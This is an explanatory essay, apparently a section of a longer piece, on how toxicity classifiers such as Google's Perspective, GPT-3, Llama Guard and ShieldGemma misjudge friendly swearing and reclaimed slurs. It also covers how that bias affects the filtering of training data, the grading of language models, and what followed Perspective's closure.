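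Such a test would start with one of Jigsaw's public datasets. Raters who know American slang and have passed Surge AI's exams would relabel its comments without seeing the old labels. Researchers would then train the same model twice with the same settings, once on the old labels and once on the new ones, and test both versions on new posts with friendly and hostile swearing. They should also include hateful posts without swear words, to check that the version trained on the new labels isn't just more lenient.

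If the new labels cut false positives sharply while the model still caught as much abuse, Chen would be right about the cause. If they barely helped, the more likely cause would be a shortage of friendly swearing in the training data. A third version could test that by keeping the old labels and adding several thousand friendly posts with swear words. Outsiders can't retrain Perspective, but they could use Detoxify, which has the same weakness.

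## Later tests, language-model filtering and the closure of Perspective, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Jigsaw described a new Perspective model, a transformer that reads text character by character and handles disguised spellings better. About a year after Surge AI's test, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested whether the new model could also handle friendly swearing.

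### The SASS benchmark

The three researchers wrote a set of 250 sentences called SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS). Eight of its ten categories contain abuse, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and class prejudice, expressed in polite words. The ninth contains ordinary sentences on no particular topic. The tenth contains harmless sentences that the researchers expected Perspective to get wrong, and 18 of these include a swear word, in the manner of "Holy f… I got the job!"

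Perspective gave all 18 a toxicity score above 0.5, the threshold Piedras and colleagues used. It scored "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off" at 0.23. The sexual harassment sentences averaged 0.22 and the harmless sentences with swearing averaged 0.81, so a moderator reviewing comments from the highest score down would see the harmless swearing long before the harassment.

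Perspective flagged 34 of the 250 sentences, including the 18 harmless ones with swear words. The researchers rated roughly 180 of the sentences toxic, and Perspective flagged only about nine of those.

The researchers designed the set to produce these poor results. They wrote 15 sentences in each category while checking Perspective's scores, so that they could keep the ones it misjudged, and then wrote 10 more without checking. At least three of the 18 swearing sentences must therefore come from the unchecked group, which is too few to estimate an error rate. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark, Perspective did nearly as well as the language model GPT-3, which had easily beaten it on SASS.

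The researchers also supplied the human ratings themselves. They decided in advance that a swear word alone doesn't make a sentence toxic, though they acknowledged that some people would disagree. I doubt that many readers would leave a discussion over "Holy f… I got the job!", but the 18 out of 18 result depends on that decision. The threshold was also much lower than Surge AI's 0.9, so the 100% and 61% figures aren't comparable.

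GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 102 million in Perspective's base model. Its results on SASS depended heavily on the prompt:

| System | Harmless swearing marked toxic | Toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-3, question only | 33% | 19% |
| GPT-3, one labeled example | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-3, two labeled examples | 83% | 52% |

With two examples in the prompt, neither containing a swear word, GPT-3 caught about half of the abuse but marked 15 of the 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. The other two prompts produced fewer false positives but missed most of the abuse. So a much larger model, trained on far more text, didn't get rid of the problem.

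### What filtering does to a harmless post

The error also matters to people who never post a comment, because developers used Perspective to build and test language models. In a 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective.

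The imaginary Britney Spears fan's post, "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!", scored 0.93 on Perspective. Jigsaw suggested two thresholds for cleaning datasets, 0.9 and 0.95. If a developer scored text from the web with Perspective and deleted everything above 0.9 before training, the post would be removed, but it would stay at a threshold of 0.95.

A filter can affect what a language model learns because it treats all similar posts the same way, whereas losing a single post would make no difference. If the developer's posts with swear words resembled Surge AI's 1,000, a threshold of 0.9 would delete 740 of them, including 305 harmless ones. The harmless share would rise from half to three quarters of the remaining 260, but the model would have far fewer examples from which to learn how people swear when they're happy.

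The finished model may still write something like the fan's post. Many researchers grade models with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. They have the model continue an opening 25 times, score each continuation with Perspective and count anything above 0.5 as toxic. The fan's post scored 0.93, so a friendly continuation like it would count as toxic and worsen the model's grade.

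One common measure is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations is rated toxic. If a model never wrote anything abusive but swore in a friendly way in 3% of its continuations, and Perspective flagged all of those, the chance that none of an opening's 25 continuations was flagged would be 0.97^25, or about 47%. The model would then get a toxic result on about 53% of openings.

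If the developer filters the training data more strictly, the model will swear less and its Perspective score will improve. But the score can't show how much of the improvement comes from a drop in abuse and how much from a drop in friendly swearing. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of evaluation circular, because the developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data and to score the model. The developer would need people to read a sample of the outputs, or at least a second classifier with different weaknesses.

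*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the grading step. The researchers had six language models write about 34 identity groups, partly with prompts that bypass the models' safeguards, and labeled 7,838 of the texts as hateful or not. GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, and 53% of its non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46% of GPT-4's.

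Perspective, used as the grader, would have marked more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts as hateful. Swearing may not explain the whole drop, though, since GPT-4's texts were also harder to read and used a wider vocabulary. The researchers don't give separate error rates for texts with and without swear words.

TweetHate, a classifier trained on tweets, did almost as well on GPT-4's texts as on GPT-3.5's, with an F1 score of 0.82 compared with 0.84. F1 combines false positives and false negatives into one number, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Perspective's score fell from 0.88 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.62 on GPT-4's.

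### Whose language the filter removes

Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective gave high toxicity scores to African-American English, to posts by or about LGBTQ people, and to reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group now uses for itself. Filtering with Perspective therefore removes a disproportionate share of this language, and they argue that models trained on the filtered text understand these communities less well.

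The over-flagging is well documented, but the effect on finished language models is less certain, because Hartmann and colleagues rely on earlier work for it rather than training models on filtered and unfiltered text themselves. The effect is still plausible, since a model trained on text where a reclaimed slur appears mostly in attacks will have trouble recognizing it as a greeting, for the same reason that Perspective has trouble with "fuck".

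### The same text, scored again in 2023

Jigsaw's retraining changed both the filter and the grades. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* reports the results of rescoring the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic openings had fallen to 11,676, from 21,744 when the collection was released in 2020. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. Among the full sentences, the number scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

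The researchers also rescored the outputs behind HELM, which publicly ranked 37 language models and had been running for less than six months. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th to 23rd on the main toxicity measure, although its text hadn't changed.

Surge AI's harmless posts might also have scored lower by then, but a general drop in scores doesn't mean that Perspective could distinguish friendly from hostile swearing. In a test that Piedras and colleagues published in January 2023, a month before the rescoring, all 18 harmless sentences with swearing still scored above 0.5.

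### Perspective closes

Jigsaw said it was closing Perspective because AI had advanced and there was "now less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind, and because it wanted to work on new challenges. Neither reason concerns Perspective's errors. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

As of early December 2026, people who already have access to Perspective can still repeat Surge AI's test until the end of the month. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets. They published the scores with each text's record number but without the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets.

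A researcher could use this archive to make a better estimate than Surge AI's by picking out the texts that contain swear words but that human raters called harmless, then counting how many scored above 0.9. The archive can't be used to score new sentences, so tests that change a single word and compare the scores, like the one by Gröndahl and colleagues, will no longer be possible unless Jigsaw releases the model.

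Detoxify is the most similar replacement for Perspective, since it also gives toxicity scores, but it has the same weakness with swearing. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and sorts harmful content into 13 categories. OpenAI can replace the model behind the service without changing its name, so the scores may become as hard to compare over time as Perspective's.

Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that take a written policy and a comment as input. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that the comment breaks the policy. Llama Guard labels the comment "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category of harm. In principle, this solves the problem of friendly swearing, because a site's policy could allow swearing that attacks nobody.

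### How newer systems treat swearing

Surge AI gave Perspective harmless and toxic posts containing swear words and reported its errors on each group. No published study appears to have done the same with OpenAI's service, Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, though several have run similar tests.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. The researchers sent over five million queries, using four public datasets with equal numbers of hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. The table shows their results for long news comments from Civil Comments and short posts from the HateXplain dataset.

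| Service | Harmless news comments flagged | Toxic news comments missed | Harmless short posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% |

Perspective had the fewest false positives on news comments, but this comparison was biased in its favor because Jigsaw's labeling scheme shaped both Perspective and the Civil Comments labels, and because the researchers kept only comments on which all raters agreed. On the short posts, Perspective did no better than Amazon or OpenAI. The false positive rates cover all harmless texts, with or without swear words, so they don't measure how well each service handles swearing.

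Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, took 30,000 comments from Civil Comments that raters had not called toxic and used a language model to find those with offensive terms. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 674 of the 1,381 comments with such terms (49%) and 1,589 of the other 28,619 (about 6%).

All eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested produced more false positives when a comment contained an offensive term, though larger models generally produced fewer. "Offensive terms" includes slurs and insults as well as swear words, so the 49% isn't a false positive rate for friendly swearing. Some of these comments may also be borderline cases that the original raters let pass. Still, even a model that handles whole sentences very well shows the same pattern as earlier classifiers.

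Language models handle swearing much better when asked about hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small models on sentences from HateCheck, which include harmless swearing such as "No fucking way". They repeated the test with many definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors.

| Model | Harmless swearing flagged as hate speech | Hateful sentences with swearing missed |
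|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 0.02% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 24% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 26% | 7.2% |

Llama 3 separated hateful from harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is encouraging, but Llama 3 may have seen HateCheck's sentences during training. Melis and colleagues could rule this out only for Flan-T5, which did worst on harmless swearing. "Is this hate speech?" is also an easier question than "Is this toxic?", because swearing that mentions no group can hardly be hate speech. Llama 3 still flagged 71% of sentences with reclaimed slurs and 94% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

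Yue counted how often Claude Haiku flags comments with "you", and also tried replacing the word. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but called it harmless when "they" replaced "you". The equivalent test for swearing would be to delete "fucking" from several thousand harmless comments and count how many verdicts change.

### Does a written policy help?

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested policy-based systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the community concerned had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or hostile. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt explained the difference between the two uses.

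Llama Guard 3 often flagged friendly uses of a slur as hate, although its policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" and these uses do neither. It put reclaimed and hostile posts in largely the same categories. WildGuard, a free model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so a stand-alone post is an unusual input for it.

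Chance and Chang's test of ShieldGemma is the best evidence on whether a site can fix the problem by rewriting its policy. They added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, and its F1 score for recognizing them rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the probability also fell by 0.06 for hostile posts, so some real abuse would be more likely to get through.

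Ordinary swearing should be easier to classify than slurs. Whether a slur is friendly often depends on who is writing, and the models didn't have that information, but "this song is fucking brilliant" is friendly no matter who posts it. The systems did best on the "b-word", which is the closest to an everyday swear word and also appears in the Britney Spears fan's third post. A site that wants to allow friendly swearing could add one sentence to ShieldGemma's policy, but it would have to test the new policy on its own comments to find out how much abuse gets through.
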